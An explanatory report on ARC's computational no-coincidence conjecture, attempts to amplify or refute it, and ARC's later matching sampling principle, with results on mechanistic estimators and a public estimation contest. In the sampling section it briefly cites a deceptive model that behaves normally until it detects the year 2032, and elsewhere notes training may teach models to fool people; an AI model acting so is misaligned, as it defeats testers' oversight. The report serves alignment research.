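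ARC's first circuit version used ordinary circuits with n input bits and one output bit, and the coincidence was that the circuit always outputs 1. ARC found two faults with it. First, some of the most natural ways to draw a deep random circuit mostly produce circuits that give the same output for every input, so one that always outputs 1 isn't surprising. Second, with a better way of drawing circuits, the conjecture would be trivial, because V could run the circuit on twenty fixed inputs and accept if it got twenty 1s, without needing any advice. Every circuit that always outputs 1 would pass, while only about one in a million random circuits would if they behaved like random functions.

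ARC then tried circuits with 2n input bits and n output bits, where the coincidence is that the output is never all zeros. The naive estimate of its probability is again e^(−2ⁿ). V can't efficiently detect this coincidence by sampling, because a typical circuit outputs all zeros on only about one input in 2ⁿ, so V would have to try about 2ⁿ inputs to distinguish it from a circuit that never does. But deep random circuits of this kind still don't behave like random functions.

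Reversible gates solve that problem because they never map two inputs to the same output, so the circuit can't lose information and collapse to a constant. The circuit acts on 3n bits so that it contains a function from 2n bits to n bits, as in the earlier version. Fixing n input bits at zero leaves 2n free, and the property concerns only n of the output bits. ARC knows of no sampling trick that works here, but would revise the statement if somebody found one.

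### Why 99 per cent?

If V had to reject every circuit without the property, rather than 99 per cent of random circuits, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, because deciding whether a circuit has the property is as hard as any problem in coNP. From any ordinary circuit C with n input bits and one output bit, we can build a reversible circuit C′ on three blocks of n bits, (x, y, z), that changes nothing when C(x) = 1 and flips every bit of z when C(x) = 0. A z of all zeros stays all zeros exactly when C(x) = 1, so C′ has the property if and only if C never outputs 1. (ARC's footnote has this the wrong way round, but that doesn't affect the conclusion.) A perfect V would therefore give a short certificate for every circuit that outputs 0 on all inputs, and through it for every "yes" instance of every problem in coNP.

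ARC's researchers share the usual view that NP and coNP differ. They think the 1 per cent matters because almost all random objects look random, but a few don't. In a very long random string of bits, for example, the share of 0s is almost certainly between 49.9 and 50.1 per cent, but a few strings fall outside that range. A verifier that may err on 1 per cent of random circuits can accept any circuit that looks unusual, such as one with a strange mix of gates, without checking whether it has the property.

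V can hardly avoid accepting some circuits that lack the property. ARC describes a circuit that leaves the first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n without any visible pattern. Only 2ⁿ different inputs to the scrambled part matter, and each hits with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so the chance of no hits is about 1/e, or 37 per cent. V must accept all the circuits of this type that have the property by luck, and unless something else distinguishes them from the other 63 per cent, it must accept those too. The conjecture allows this because circuits that ignore a third of their wires are very rare.

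The 99 per cent figure is arbitrary. ARC's researchers suspect that V could reject all but an exponentially small share of random circuits, but they chose a round number to make a bold claim without working out how much computation V needs at different rejection rates. They say many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false.

### Raising the 99 per cent

In March 2025, de Bona published *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, which gives a way to turn a V that works at 99 per cent into a more accurate one. A circuit is a false positive if it lacks the property but V accepts it for some π. Whether a circuit is a false positive is an NP question, because a "yes" can be certified by one hit, which shows that the circuit lacks the property, and one π that makes V accept. Whether a circuit lacks the property is NP-complete, so every other NP question can be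 efficiently translated into it. So some efficient translation turns each false positive into a circuit without the property, and every other circuit into one with it.

The improved verifier runs V on both the original circuit and its translation, and accepts only if V accepts both. Circuits with the property still pass, but a false positive fails if V rejects its translation. De Bona assumes that some suitable translation always makes at least a fixed share of the false positives fail, and repeats the procedure. If that share were a tenth, 22 rounds would reduce the error from 1 per cent to below 0.1 per cent. The verifier would still run in polynomial time for any fixed error rate ε, but its running time might grow exponentially in 1/ε.

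De Bona finds the assumption reasonable because a translation that passes through an unrelated problem would probably remove whatever structure caused V's false positive. But a translation could turn false positives only into other false positives, and then the extra test would not help. Hilton saw no particular reason for the assumption to hold. He also thought the amplified conjecture was plausible in its own right, so even an unconditional version of the result wouldn't have reduced his confidence in the principle much.

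A more efficient amplification would be more awkward for ARC, because it would make the conjecture equivalent to NP = coNP. There are only exponentially many circuits of a given size, so if V's running time grew in proportion to log(1/ε), V could get its error rate below a single circuit's share in polynomial time, which would mean it made no mistakes. De Bona suggested that stronger assumptions might give such a bound. ARC's researchers thought it unlikely that anyone could show the equivalence so easily.

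### A version for neural networks

ARC cares about circuits mainly as a simple model of neural networks. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) looked for neural networks that could replace the circuits. The untrained networks had to behave like random functions, as random reversible circuits are supposed to, so that a striking regularity in their outputs would be a real coincidence.

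Whether a network does so depends on its activation function, the non-linear function that each unit applies to its input. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Its average output is positive, which makes different inputs look more alike at every layer. Under the paper's formula, two uncorrelated inputs have a correlation of about 0.32 after one application of ReLU and 0.49 after two, and the correlation approaches 1 in a very deep network. If the activation function instead averages zero over normally distributed inputs, the correlation shrinks exponentially with depth. The function tanh has this property, and so does ReLU shifted down by about 0.4. Using an approximation that ignores some small effects of finite width, Dunbar and Aaronson prove that, for non-linear activation functions, the correlation shrinks this way if and only if the average is zero.

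Their version of the conjecture concerns random tanh networks with n inputs, n outputs and depth proportional to log n. A network has the rare property if no input of 1s and −1s gives an output whose n entries are all negative. As before, for each network with the property there must be some π that makes V accept, and for 99 per cent of random networks there must be no such π.

This statement seems to need a correction. There are 2ⁿ such inputs, and if the outputs behave like independent random signs, each input has a 2⁻ⁿ probability of giving all negative outputs. The expected number of inputs that do so is then 1 rather than 2ⁿ, and about 37 per cent of random networks would have the property. V cannot accept that 37 per cent and still reject 99 per cent of random networks. The repair looks easy, since considering only half of the outputs would lower the estimated share of networks with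 the property to about e^(−2^(n/2)).

Dunbar and Aaronson show only that the dependence between the networks' outputs is polynomially small, while for reversible circuits it is exponentially small. Networks might need exponentially large width to match that. Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether their version of the conjecture is true.

### Evidence and current status

There is little direct evidence for ARC's conjecture. Eric Neyman, who wrote the post announcing it, reports that ARC experimented with small reversible circuits that have the property, and that the structure responsible was obvious at a glance. But small circuits are a weak test, because with n = 3 about one random shuffle in 10,000 has the property by chance. Having the property by chance would be an outrageous coincidence only in larger circuits, where structure may be much harder to see.

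In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Michael Winer, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives another example of the principle, a random reversible circuit that leaves every input unchanged. A random shuffle of all N-bit strings does this with probability 1/(2ᴺ)!. Winer admits that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem about identifying structure and using it, and writes that continued failure to find good toy examples would be "a huge red flag".

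Winer also discusses obfuscation, which means rewriting a program so that no efficient observer learns anything from its code beyond its inputs and outputs. Most cryptographers believe this is possible. Someone could obfuscate the bit-flipping circuit, and nobody looking at the result would see why it has the property. The conjecture would still stand, because it requires only that a good π exists, not that anyone can find it. Here π could contain the original circuit and the random choices made in obfuscating it, and V could repeat the process and compare the results. But obfuscation is a serious problem for ARC's wider plan, because ARC needs to find explanations for real networks. Winer proposes getting around this by watching a network during training and recording structure as it forms.

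As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have proved or refuted the conjecture. Refuting it would prove that NP ≠ coNP, and therefore that P ≠ NP, because if NP and coNP were equal, a perfect V would exist and the conjecture would be true. De Bona, who leans towards thinking the conjecture false, expects a refutation to be hard for this reason.

A refutation also couldn't consist of an explicit family of circuits and a proof that they all have the property, because V could be an ordinary proof checker, and that proof, with minor changes, would serve as the advice for every circuit in the family. When a reader made this point, Neyman replied that a refutation could still be non-constructive. It would show that for every V, some circuit with the property has no advice that V accepts, without identifying the circuit.

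When ARC published the conjecture in 2025, it said that its agenda depended at least partly on its belief in the conjecture, but that it hadn't worked on it directly for some time. None of the recent posts listed on ARC's website in November 2026 announces a proof or a refutation. Most of ARC's recent technical work concerns the matching sampling principle, a later claim about estimating what a network does without relying on samples. The informal belief has not changed, however. In *returning to arc*, Christiano still cites Gowers's principle to support the bet that good explanations exist.

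## What would ARC do if its conjecture were refuted, and what if it were proved?

ARC has said how it might react if its conjecture turned out to be false, but it has not described any way a proof would change its plans. This is partly because the conjecture supports only the beginning of the argument for ARC's agenda.

The argument starts from Gowers's principle that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason behind it. A trained neural network is a mathematical object, and its loss (a measure of its errors) on its training data is far lower than a random network's. ARC finds this surprising and thinks it must have an explanation in the network's structure. If a computer could find the explanation, ARC would use it for safety tasks. Its post names mechanistic anomaly detection, which means noticing when a network gets a good-looking result by an unusual mechanism, and tail risk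 estimation, which means estimating the probability of behaviour too rare to appear in tests.

| Step in the argument | What a proof of the conjecture would add |
|---|---|
| Surprising mathematical facts have explanations | Support, for one property of reversible circuits |
| A trained network's low loss has an explanation | Support by analogy only |
| The explanation is short enough to use | Little, because π can have any polynomial length |
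| A computer can find the explanation | Nothing |
| The explanation helps with safety tasks | Nothing |

An explanation of polynomial length can still be too long to use. If its length were the square of the number of parameters, the explanation for a trillion-parameter network would have 10²⁴ symbols. ARC believes the conjecture probably holds even if the length of π must be roughly proportional to the size of the circuit. Christiano wrote in 2026 that for a trillion-parameter network, ARC hopes for an explanation with roughly a trillion parameters. ARC therefore needs this stronger version of the conjecture, which a proof of the published version wouldn't establish.

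Unlike the property P, low loss can also be checked by sampling. Anyone can estimate a network's average loss by running it on a sample of inputs, but P holds only if something happens on none of 2²ⁿ inputs, which sampling can't confirm. This makes P closer to what a safety team would like to know, that a model never does anything catastrophic. ARC wants to explain low loss because the explanation might also cover inputs that nobody has sampled. One reader of ARC's post proposed restating the conjecture for transformers (the networks behind chatbots) that predict text with low loss. That would be closer to ARC's real subject, but a verifier might then succeed by testing the transformer on sample text, without any explanation of how it works.

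Real networks also learn facts that nothing inside them could explain. For example, GPT-2 predicts "Obama" after "Barack" because the words appeared in that order in its training text. A theorist who left ARC in January 2025 thought the agenda was most likely to fail here. If an explanation may treat "Obama follows Barack" as a brute fact, it might treat "the model behaves well when tested" the same way. Winer answers that ARC can learn about the world from samples as long as it analyses the model mechanistically. Training has optimized the model's parameters to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, but nothing has optimized the world in that way. The conjecture doesn't bear on this dispute because its circuits have no training data.

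### What ARC said about a refutation

ARC was tentative about whether a refutation would change its direction. It wrote that a refutation "may cause us to lose faith" in explainable networks, and in a forum version of the post it called the belief "at least partly load-bearing" for its agenda. ARC didn't name a new direction or say how much of the old one it would keep. It also set aside refutations that merely exploit a mistake in the conjecture's statement.

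To refute the conjecture, a mathematician would have to show that every polynomial-time verifier either accepts too many random circuits or misses a circuit with the property. The natural approach is to look for circuits that have the property for no reason that a short string could express. The objection to this approach is that a proof about an explicit family of circuits would itself serve as advice.

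For example, if the proof covers an infinite list of circuits in 50 pages, π can be those pages plus a circuit's position on the list. V checks the proof, generates the circuit at that position and compares it with the one it received.

This argument works only if V can generate the circuits quickly. But a mathematician could define a circuit as the first one of its size that has the property and that a given V rejects. Finding it would take an exponential search, so V couldn't confirm that it had received the right one. The argument also wouldn't cover the non-constructive refutation that Neyman described, which wouldn't produce the circuit at all.

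Complexity theorists already have results of this kind. In 1949 Claude Shannon proved that most Boolean functions need enormous circuits by showing that there are far more functions than small circuits. His proof doesn't identify a single hard function. Counting alone won't refute ARC's conjecture, because the missed circuits must also have a very rare property, and any refutation would also prove that NP ≠ coNP.

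A recipe that turned any verifier into explicit circuits that defeat it would face a version of the reader's objection. Suppose we apply the recipe to a verifier that checks formal proofs from the ZFC axioms. If ZFC could prove that the resulting circuits have the property, the verifier would accept that proof as advice, and the recipe would have failed. Proving that the recipe works would therefore require an assumption beyond ZFC, such as that ZFC never proves a false statement of this type.

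De Bona's *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, under an extra assumption, refuting any of the amplified versions of the conjecture, such as one in which V rejects 99.9 per cent of random circuits, would also refute the original.

### How much of the agenda would a refutation damage?

Dunbar and Aaronson think a refutation would be evidence that "inscrutable circuits can be common", and that we should then expect to find them inside AI models. That seems too strong, because the conjecture is false even if each verifier misses just one circuit at each of infinitely many sizes, and those circuits might be so strange that no training process would produce one. A proof that most circuits with the property have no usable advice would be much worse news for ARC.

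ARC's small-circuit experiments used circuits drawn at random from all those with the property. These circuits had obvious structure, which is mild evidence that typical circuits with the property are explainable, at least when small. We can infer little from this about the worst circuit, which is the one needed for a refutation.

If rare circuits refuted the conjecture, ARC could retreat to the claim that networks produced by training have explanations. Winer uses AlphaZero, a game-playing system that learned without a training set, to show why this might be true. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed are enough to reproduce the network, so AlphaZero has a short description whether or not the conjecture is true. However, recreating the network from that description means repeating the training. Winer suggests that a useful explanation might add a series of longer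 programs that run faster and faster.

A refutation would also leave ARC's current work on random networks intact. Its estimators predict such a network's average output from its weights, without needing advice about the network's structure. ARC expects to need advice for trained networks, and a refutation would weaken the belief it relies on there, that whenever a heuristic estimate is badly wrong, a better argument exists that would correct it.

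A refutation might do more damage now than when ARC published the conjecture. In 2025, ARC still allowed that its explanations might have to treat some purely computational facts as brute facts, such as a chess queen being worth nine pawns. Christiano wrote in 2026 that ARC now expects to explain everything in a purely computational system. For example, ARC should be able to estimate how much losing its queen reduces a model's chance of beating a given opponent, more accurately than by playing out a set of games. Christiano welcomed the change because it makes ARC's claims easier to falsify. It also means ARC could no longer dismiss an unexplained computation as an exception.

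### What would a proof provide?

If someone proved the conjecture by constructing a verifier, ARC might gain a program that checks heuristic arguments, much as existing programs check formal proofs. ARC hopes that π would be a heuristic argument written in a formal language, but mathematicians don't yet have a formal language for such arguments.

But a verifier could satisfy the conjecture without checking anything that a mathematician would call a reason. For example, V could treat π as a computer program, run it for a limited time, and accept if the program prints the circuit and is at least 8 bits shorter than the circuit's ordinary description. There are so few programs this short that fewer than 1 in 128 random circuits could pass, which satisfies the 99 per cent requirement.

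This V would meet the other requirement if every circuit with the property had a slightly shorter description that a computer could quickly expand into the circuit. Winer notes that any strange property of an object shortens the smallest program that can produce it. Circuits with the property are rare, so writing down a circuit's position on a list of them takes fewer bits than writing down all its gates. But compiling that list takes exponential time, and nobody knows whether every such circuit also has a shortened description that expands quickly.

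If one does, the conjecture is true, but π might show only that the circuit is unusual, without helping anyone see why no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. ARC concedes that its conjecture allows verifiers whose advice can't naturally be read as a description of structure. A proof that relied on such a verifier would be a striking result in complexity theory, but it would give ARC little to build on.

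ARC doesn't expect a proof, since it thinks the conjecture, if true, is probably independent of ZFC. The obstacle is circuits that have the property by luck. The estimates for n = 20 put their expected number below 10^(−385,000), and it falls extremely fast as n grows, but a proof would still have to rule them out at every size or show that V accepts them too.

It is easier to show that a particular V fails than that it works. If V misses a circuit with the property, a computer could in principle show this by running the circuit on every relevant input and trying V with every allowed π. But even if V never misses one, there may be no proof of that. Any trust in V would then be like cryptographers' trust in a cipher that has survived years of attacks. ARC hasn't said how much testing would convince it.

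### Who doubts the conjecture, and why?

Neyman, who did a doctorate in Columbia University's theory group, reports that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. This is an impression based on discussions with a few professors, not a survey. Such doubts are unsurprising, since most of the field rejects NP = coNP.

Some readers of ARC's post doubted the principle behind it. One objection, which drew on Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, was that some simple programs can be explained only by running them. On this view, most mathematical truths have no explanation beyond a check that they hold. Hilton's distinction between ordinary luck and outrageous coincidence answers the examples of ordinary programs, because those programs do nothing very improbable, but it doesn't show that every improbable fact has a short explanation.

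Another objection used Gödel's speed-up theorem. Adding axioms to a formal system can shorten some proofs enormously, so the original system must have theorems that are short to state but astronomically long to prove. Patterns in mathematics can also hold for a very long time before they fail. The reader thought it would itself be an enormous coincidence if the two never occurred together, producing a remarkable fact with no short reason.

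ARC replied that a reason need not be a proof. It cited the mathematician John Conway's word "probvious", which describes statements that have a convincing heuristic argument but perhaps no proof. The sceptics answered that any formal system of heuristic arguments would have Gödelian limits of its own.

This worry is serious because V is a fixed algorithm, but V is less constrained than a proof system. A circuit could search for a contradiction in V's rules and have the property only if there is none to find. A proof system may have no short way to certify that the search will fail. V could accept the circuit as soon as π pointed out the search procedure, because V is allowed to accept a few unusual circuits that lack the property, and random circuits almost never contain such a procedure. A Gödel-style circuit would also have to look random to defeat V, and the standard constructions do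 not look random.

The Hadamard conjecture, a more awkward example for ARC, says that for every multiple of 4, there is a square grid of that size, filled with 1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected this to be true, but ARC's researchers looked for a simple heuristic argument and didn't find one. The theorist who left in January 2025 observed that this committed ARC to believing either that the conjecture is false or that everyone had missed a simple explanation.

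After about three months at ARC, Dmitry Vaintrob, who helped extend ARC's early result about triangles, concluded that the plan to combine statistics and logic in one language of heuristic arguments was misguided. ARC's examples from number theory seemed to Vaintrob to be coincidental overlaps, just as DNA interests both chemists and information theorists without any grand theory uniting chemistry with information. Vaintrob later changed position in ARC's favour.

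A conversation with Scott Aaronson in early 2025 led Vaintrob to see the no-coincidence principle as the missing piece. Suppose we want a full account of why some circuits always output 0. One circuit might test cases of the Riemann hypothesis and output 1 only if it finds an exception, so to explain it we need to know that the hypothesis is true. Another circuit's output might depend on only three input bits. Those bits have 8 settings, so if that part of the circuit is otherwise random, it outputs 0 on all of them with a probability of 1 in 256. A full account needs both logical explanations like the first and statistical ones like the second.

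Although no one had proved ARC's conjecture, it helped to change the mind of one critic, Vaintrob, who still accepted only part of ARC's case. Gödel's theorems would still be an obstacle to a fully general version of the principle, and cryptography can hide the reason for a circuit's behaviour from anyone without the key. Vaintrob also thought that ARC's results weren't yet strong enough to show that the field was productive, and wanted more work on particular systems.

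### Is the conjecture two-sided for ARC?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had already turned to other work when it published the conjecture. According to *Competing with sampling*, ARC reorganized its research in 2025 around outperforming random sampling at understanding a network's outputs. It preferred this goal because it was more concrete and closer to useful applications, and it reports its fastest progress since at least 2022.

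This was a reasonable choice if ARC thought the conjecture was unlikely to be resolved soon, since working on it would then have done little to inform ARC's plans. But ARC also reorganized its work while a belief that supported the agenda remained untested. A refutation would now most likely come from someone outside ARC. ARC has a newer principle, working estimators and recent progress to weigh against a refutation, so it may be less ready to change direction than it was when it wrote the post.

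ARC named a possible change of plan only for a refutation of its conjecture. A proof could in principle lead ARC to expand, but *returning to arc* already forecast rapid growth within a few months while the conjecture was still open. A proof might not win over ARC's critics either. The theorist who left in January 2025 doubted the no-coincidence principle but worried more about the later steps, and gave the ambitious version of the agenda almost no chance of working.

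Proof of the conjecture, as well as refutation, could change ARC's strategy if it came with a V that did more than satisfy the formal statement. V's advice would have to explain why a circuit has the property, and there would have to be a practical way to find that advice for circuits nobody had designed by hand. The method would also have to work on neural networks, using an amount of compute comparable to training them. ARC now learns to build estimators largely one architecture at a time, and Winer suggests handing different architectures to different academics. With such a V, ARC could move people from that work to building a general system for finding explanations.

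A counterexample to that V would also be useful, because it would give researchers a specific circuit to study, which a non-constructive refutation would not. If the circuit had structure that V's language couldn't express, researchers could add that structure to the language and try again. If repeated additions failed, ARC would have a reason to stop looking for a general language of explanations, provided it had decided beforehand how many failures were enough.

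## Can smaller cases give an earlier verdict?

The no-coincidence conjecture is precisely stated, but it could stay open for decades, and knowing only whether it is true would not show ARC how to explain a neural network. In 2025, ARC turned to another claim, the matching sampling principle (MSP). No one can formally refute the MSP, because one of its terms is undefined. But it makes a separate prediction for each kind of network, and researchers can test some of those predictions within months.

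The principle also gave the Alignment Research Center (ARC) a way to measure progress. ARC had long wanted mechanistic estimates, which deduce a system's average behaviour from its structure. But as ARC explains in *Competing with sampling*, it had no benchmark for deciding when such an estimate was good enough. It now uses random sampling, which estimates a network's average output by running the network on random inputs, and asks whether its own methods are at least as accurate for the same amount of computing.

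### Why ARC wants to beat sampling

ARC wants to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic, and then train the model until that estimate is low enough. Sampling is a poor way to make the estimate if catastrophes are rare. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Testers could run such a model many times without seeing anything wrong.

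Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three conditions all hold, and each holds on one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸, and a tester would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see one. A tester who had worked out from the model's structure that the conditions are independent could instead use about three million runs, a million to estimate each probability, and multiply the results.

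The shortcut relies on the three conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. So the estimator needs reliable information about the model's structure.

### The principle in full

Let M be an architecture, such as a type of neural network, and θ its parameters. Given an input x, the network returns a number M_θ(x), and we want its average over random inputs. ARC's first version of the principle was that every architecture has an estimator G, and every θ has an explanation π, such that for every tolerance ε above zero, G meets three requirements:

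- It takes no longer than a constant multiple of 1/ε² runs of the network.
- Its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output.
- It is mechanistic.

The first two requirements match what sampling achieves with 1/ε² samples. If ε = 0.01, G has about as much time as 10,000 runs of the network would take. If the network outputs 0 and 1 equally often, the variance is 0.25, and G's error must be at most 0.005.

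The explanation must be no longer than a constant multiple of θ's length. ARC's plans require this roughly linear limit, but the published no-coincidence conjecture doesn't include it. G also doesn't have to check whether π is accurate, unlike the verifier V, which has to reject bad advice.

This first version fails because π can simply state the average. G would copy the number from π and be exactly right without using anything about the network's structure. ARC's solution was to give the network a second input, c, called the context. Now π has to be fixed before c is chosen at random, and G must estimate the average over x for that particular c. The error requirement becomes:

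E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]]

E_c and E_x are averages over random contexts and random inputs. For a pair of chess programs, c could be a starting position and x the random choices that the programs make during the game. G would then have to estimate how often the first program wins from a position chosen after π was written. If c has 100 bits, there are about 10³⁰ possible contexts, so π is too short to list the answers and has to contain information that helps G with most contexts.

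### The undefined word

Sampling meets the time limit and, on average, the error bound, so the principle would be almost trivial without the word "mechanistic". The Alignment Research Center has no formal definition of the word, but Michael Winer, who works there, gives a working rule, which is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour.

For example, suppose a network takes 20-bit inputs, of which there are about a million, and a simple heuristic argument puts its average output at 0. G then runs the network on 100 inputs and gets a 1 every time. A sampler would estimate the average at about 1. A mechanistic estimator would add up the 100 ones, keep the estimate of 0 for all the other inputs, and return about 0.0001. As Winer points out, a mechanistic estimator can pick the 100 inputs at random, as long as it doesn't treat them as representative of the rest.

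If the network always outputs 1, this answer is terrible. ARC claims that in that case there is a short explanation of why the network does so, and that G will give the right answer once π supplies that explanation.

ARC's intuition is easiest to see with a smaller discrepancy. Suppose a heuristic argument puts a circuit's average output at 0.5, but the true average is 0.49, a difference a sampler could detect with about 10,000 runs. Perhaps several gates reuse the same inputs, which creates correlations that π can describe. Or perhaps only 10 of the circuit's 100 input bits matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49 per cent of their 1,024 settings. Then π only needs to list the bits that matter, and G can run all 1,024 settings.

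If G has time for only 512 of those settings, it will do only slightly better than sampling, so ARC claims only that mechanistic estimators can match sampling in general. ARC expects an estimator that matches sampling everywhere to do much better on highly structured systems, such as trained networks.

### Cases without training

Each architecture gives a smaller conjecture, that some mechanistic estimator matches sampling on systems of that kind. ARC started with the geometry problem of estimating what share of all directions lies inside k randomly oriented half-spaces at once. A half-space is everything on one side of a flat boundary. If the boundaries were all at right angles to each other, each would cut the share in half, so ten half-spaces would leave 1/1,024. Random boundaries in many dimensions are only roughly at right angles, so the estimator has to account for their actual angles.

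ARC's algorithm adds one half-space at a time and approximates the region so far with a low-degree polynomial, whose average it can calculate exactly at the end. With more time, it can use a polynomial of higher degree. In 100 dimensions, the time needed for 10,000 samples allows degree 2, and the time needed for a million allows degree 3.

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* calls this kind of method a deduction–projection estimator, because it alternates between an exact step and a simplification that stops the calculation from growing exponentially. ARC has used the same approach to estimate the permanents of random matrices and how often a random logical formula is satisfied. But ARC has no general solution for half-spaces whose orientations favour some directions over others, or for half-spaces chosen by a learning algorithm.

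ARC then moved on to random multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). An MLP is a plain neural network in which each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix and then applies an activation function such as ReLU. With random weights, it resembles a network before training.

The method here is cumulant propagation. Cumulants are statistics that describe a probability distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means, the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and the higher-order ones measure how far the distribution is from normal. The algorithm starts with the cumulants of the random inputs and calculates how each layer changes them until it reaches the mean of the output, without running the network on any input. For example, if a unit receives a normally distributed number with mean 0 and variance 1, its average output after ReLU is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40.

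After the first activation function, the distributions are no longer exactly normal, so the algorithm has to track higher-order cumulants to be more accurate. This soon requires a lot of computation. A layer of 256 units has 65,536 second-order cumulants if we count every ordered pair, and nearly 17 million third-order ones. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) reduce the computation in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* by storing the largest table in compressed form.

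They prove that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough error ε, their best algorithm needs time proportional to n/ε² on a network of width n. Sampling needs time proportional to n²/ε². The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLU. On networks 256 units wide, the best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times as efficient with four. With eight hidden layers, they began to do worse than sampling when they tracked fourth-order cumulants.

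The results for rare events matter more for safety. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, the algorithm estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with an error of less than 30 per cent. Sampling with that much computation would usually produce no such event. However, these comparisons count arithmetic operations, and the current code often takes longer to run than sampling.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) introduced cumulant propagation in 2022, but the original method wasn't accurate enough. A unit's covariance with itself is much larger than its covariance with other units, and cutting the calculation short produced errors that didn't shrink as the network got wider. Wu and colleagues handle terms with repeated units separately, and without that and one other change their method no longer matches sampling. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports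 that the researchers found these details only because they had set out to beat sampling. This is good evidence that the principle is useful as a target, whether or not it is true.

### Cases with training

Random half-spaces and random MLPs have no learned structure, so π can be empty. They test whether deduction can compete with sampling, but not whether trained networks have short explanations. ARC compares random networks to the base case of a proof by induction, and training to the much harder inductive step.

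The first case that needs an explanation is a network with one very wide hidden layer, where only the weights after that layer are trained. Cumulant propagation isn't expected to work here, because training can make high-order cumulants larger than the low-order ones the algorithm keeps. ARC plans to write the network as a polynomial in its inputs and put the coefficients in π. G can then express the cumulants of the output as an infinite sum and compute enough of its terms.

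By November 2025, ARC had found that π can hold the necessary coefficients if the hidden layer is wide enough, and believed it could learn them during training. ARC could add up the terms by brute force if the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input, but was still looking for a faster method for layers that are merely large. It hasn't announced a full solution since.

ARC has also tried to explain small networks in which every layer is trained. Hilton (2026) released *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters that ARC trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The largest that ARC believes it more or less understands has 32 parameters, and a trillion-parameter model is about 30 billion times as large. ARC put substantial effort into a network with 432 parameters but failed to understand it fully.

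In a discussion below *returning to arc*, Christiano said that explaining the AlgZoo models would be "a huge milestone". One reader claimed to have done this for the 432-parameter network by calculating its accuracy of 95.3 per cent from the weights. But the reader kept the code private, so others couldn't check the claim. Even a correct accuracy figure might not satisfy ARC, which wants an explanation that can also be used to answer other questions about the network.

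Success and failure would mean different things in each case:

| Case | What success shows | What lasting failure would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Random half-spaces | Deduction can match sampling on a simple problem | The principle fails even without learned structure |
| Random MLPs | Deduction can cope with several layers, if they are wide | Errors build up with depth faster than anyone can correct them |
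| Trained second layer | An explanation can record what training added to one layer | Methods for random networks don't extend to even lightly trained ones |
| AlgZoo models | Small, fully trained networks have usable explanations | Explaining a network is much harder than training it |

ARC has succeeded in the first case, and in the second for wide enough networks of fixed depth. It has partial results in the third, and in AlgZoo it has explained only the smallest models. So its successes are mostly in the cases where the principle is least in doubt.

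### A public test

In late May 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) opened a public contest, run with the competition platform AIcrowd, to estimate a random MLP's average outputs within a fixed computing budget (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*). The prizes totaled more than $150,000, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026). Contestants could use any method, including sampling, but ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic.

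Phase 1 used networks with 32 layers of 256 units each, and the results were not what ARC had hoped for. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the best methods tended to be variations of sampling.

*A technique census of Phase 1*, a contestant's survey of the published entries, gives some idea of why. One team found that ARC's third-order method had a 46-fold advantage over sampling at a depth of 4 layers but only a 1.3-fold advantage at 32, where it also became unstable. The fourth-order version ran out of memory. Using a mechanistic estimate of the middle layers to correct sampling results made one team's sampler about 2.4 times as efficient. The survey doesn't cover the leading contestants' methods because they hadn't published them.

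For Phase 2, the organisers made the networks wider and shallower, with 1,024 units in each of 16 layers, to make cumulant methods more competitive. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error of their method depends on depth divided by width. That ratio fell from 1/8 in Phase 1 to 1/64 in Phase 2, the same as in the four-layer networks on which their method had beaten sampling by a factor of 10 to 100.

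Changing the networks makes sense for improving cumulant methods, but it makes Phase 2 a weaker test of ARC's prediction. ARC had already proved that its algorithm beats sampling on networks that are wide enough for their depth, so a win for a mechanistic method would be less surprising in Phase 2 than in Phase 1. Submissions closed on 17 October 2026 and the winners were due in mid-November, but the final results don't appear to be public as of early December.

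Phase 1 doesn't refute the principle for deep random networks. ARC's prediction was about the best possible algorithm, and contestants had only weeks to find one. The principle also ignores constant factors in running time, so an estimator could satisfy it and still lose at a particular size. But the result does count against the idea that mechanistic methods would soon win once enough people worked on them. Because "mechanistic" is undefined, people may also disagree about whether ARC's prediction came true if a mixture of deduction and sampling wins Phase 2.

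### How would ARC know it was failing?

Winer calls continued failure to find good toy examples of structure a "huge red flag". These are simple systems for which researchers can identify the structure, write it down as advice and use it to improve an estimate. As of June 2026, ARC didn't fully understand any non-trivial example, so by Winer's account the warning sign was already partly present. But Winer didn't say how long the failure would have to continue, or what ARC would do about it.

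The second of the two bets in *returning to arc* is much riskier than the first. Christiano describes it as the claim that explaining what a network does is not much harder than training the network to do it. He thinks a failure could well become clear within 6 to 12 months, a period that will end in about the summer of 2027.

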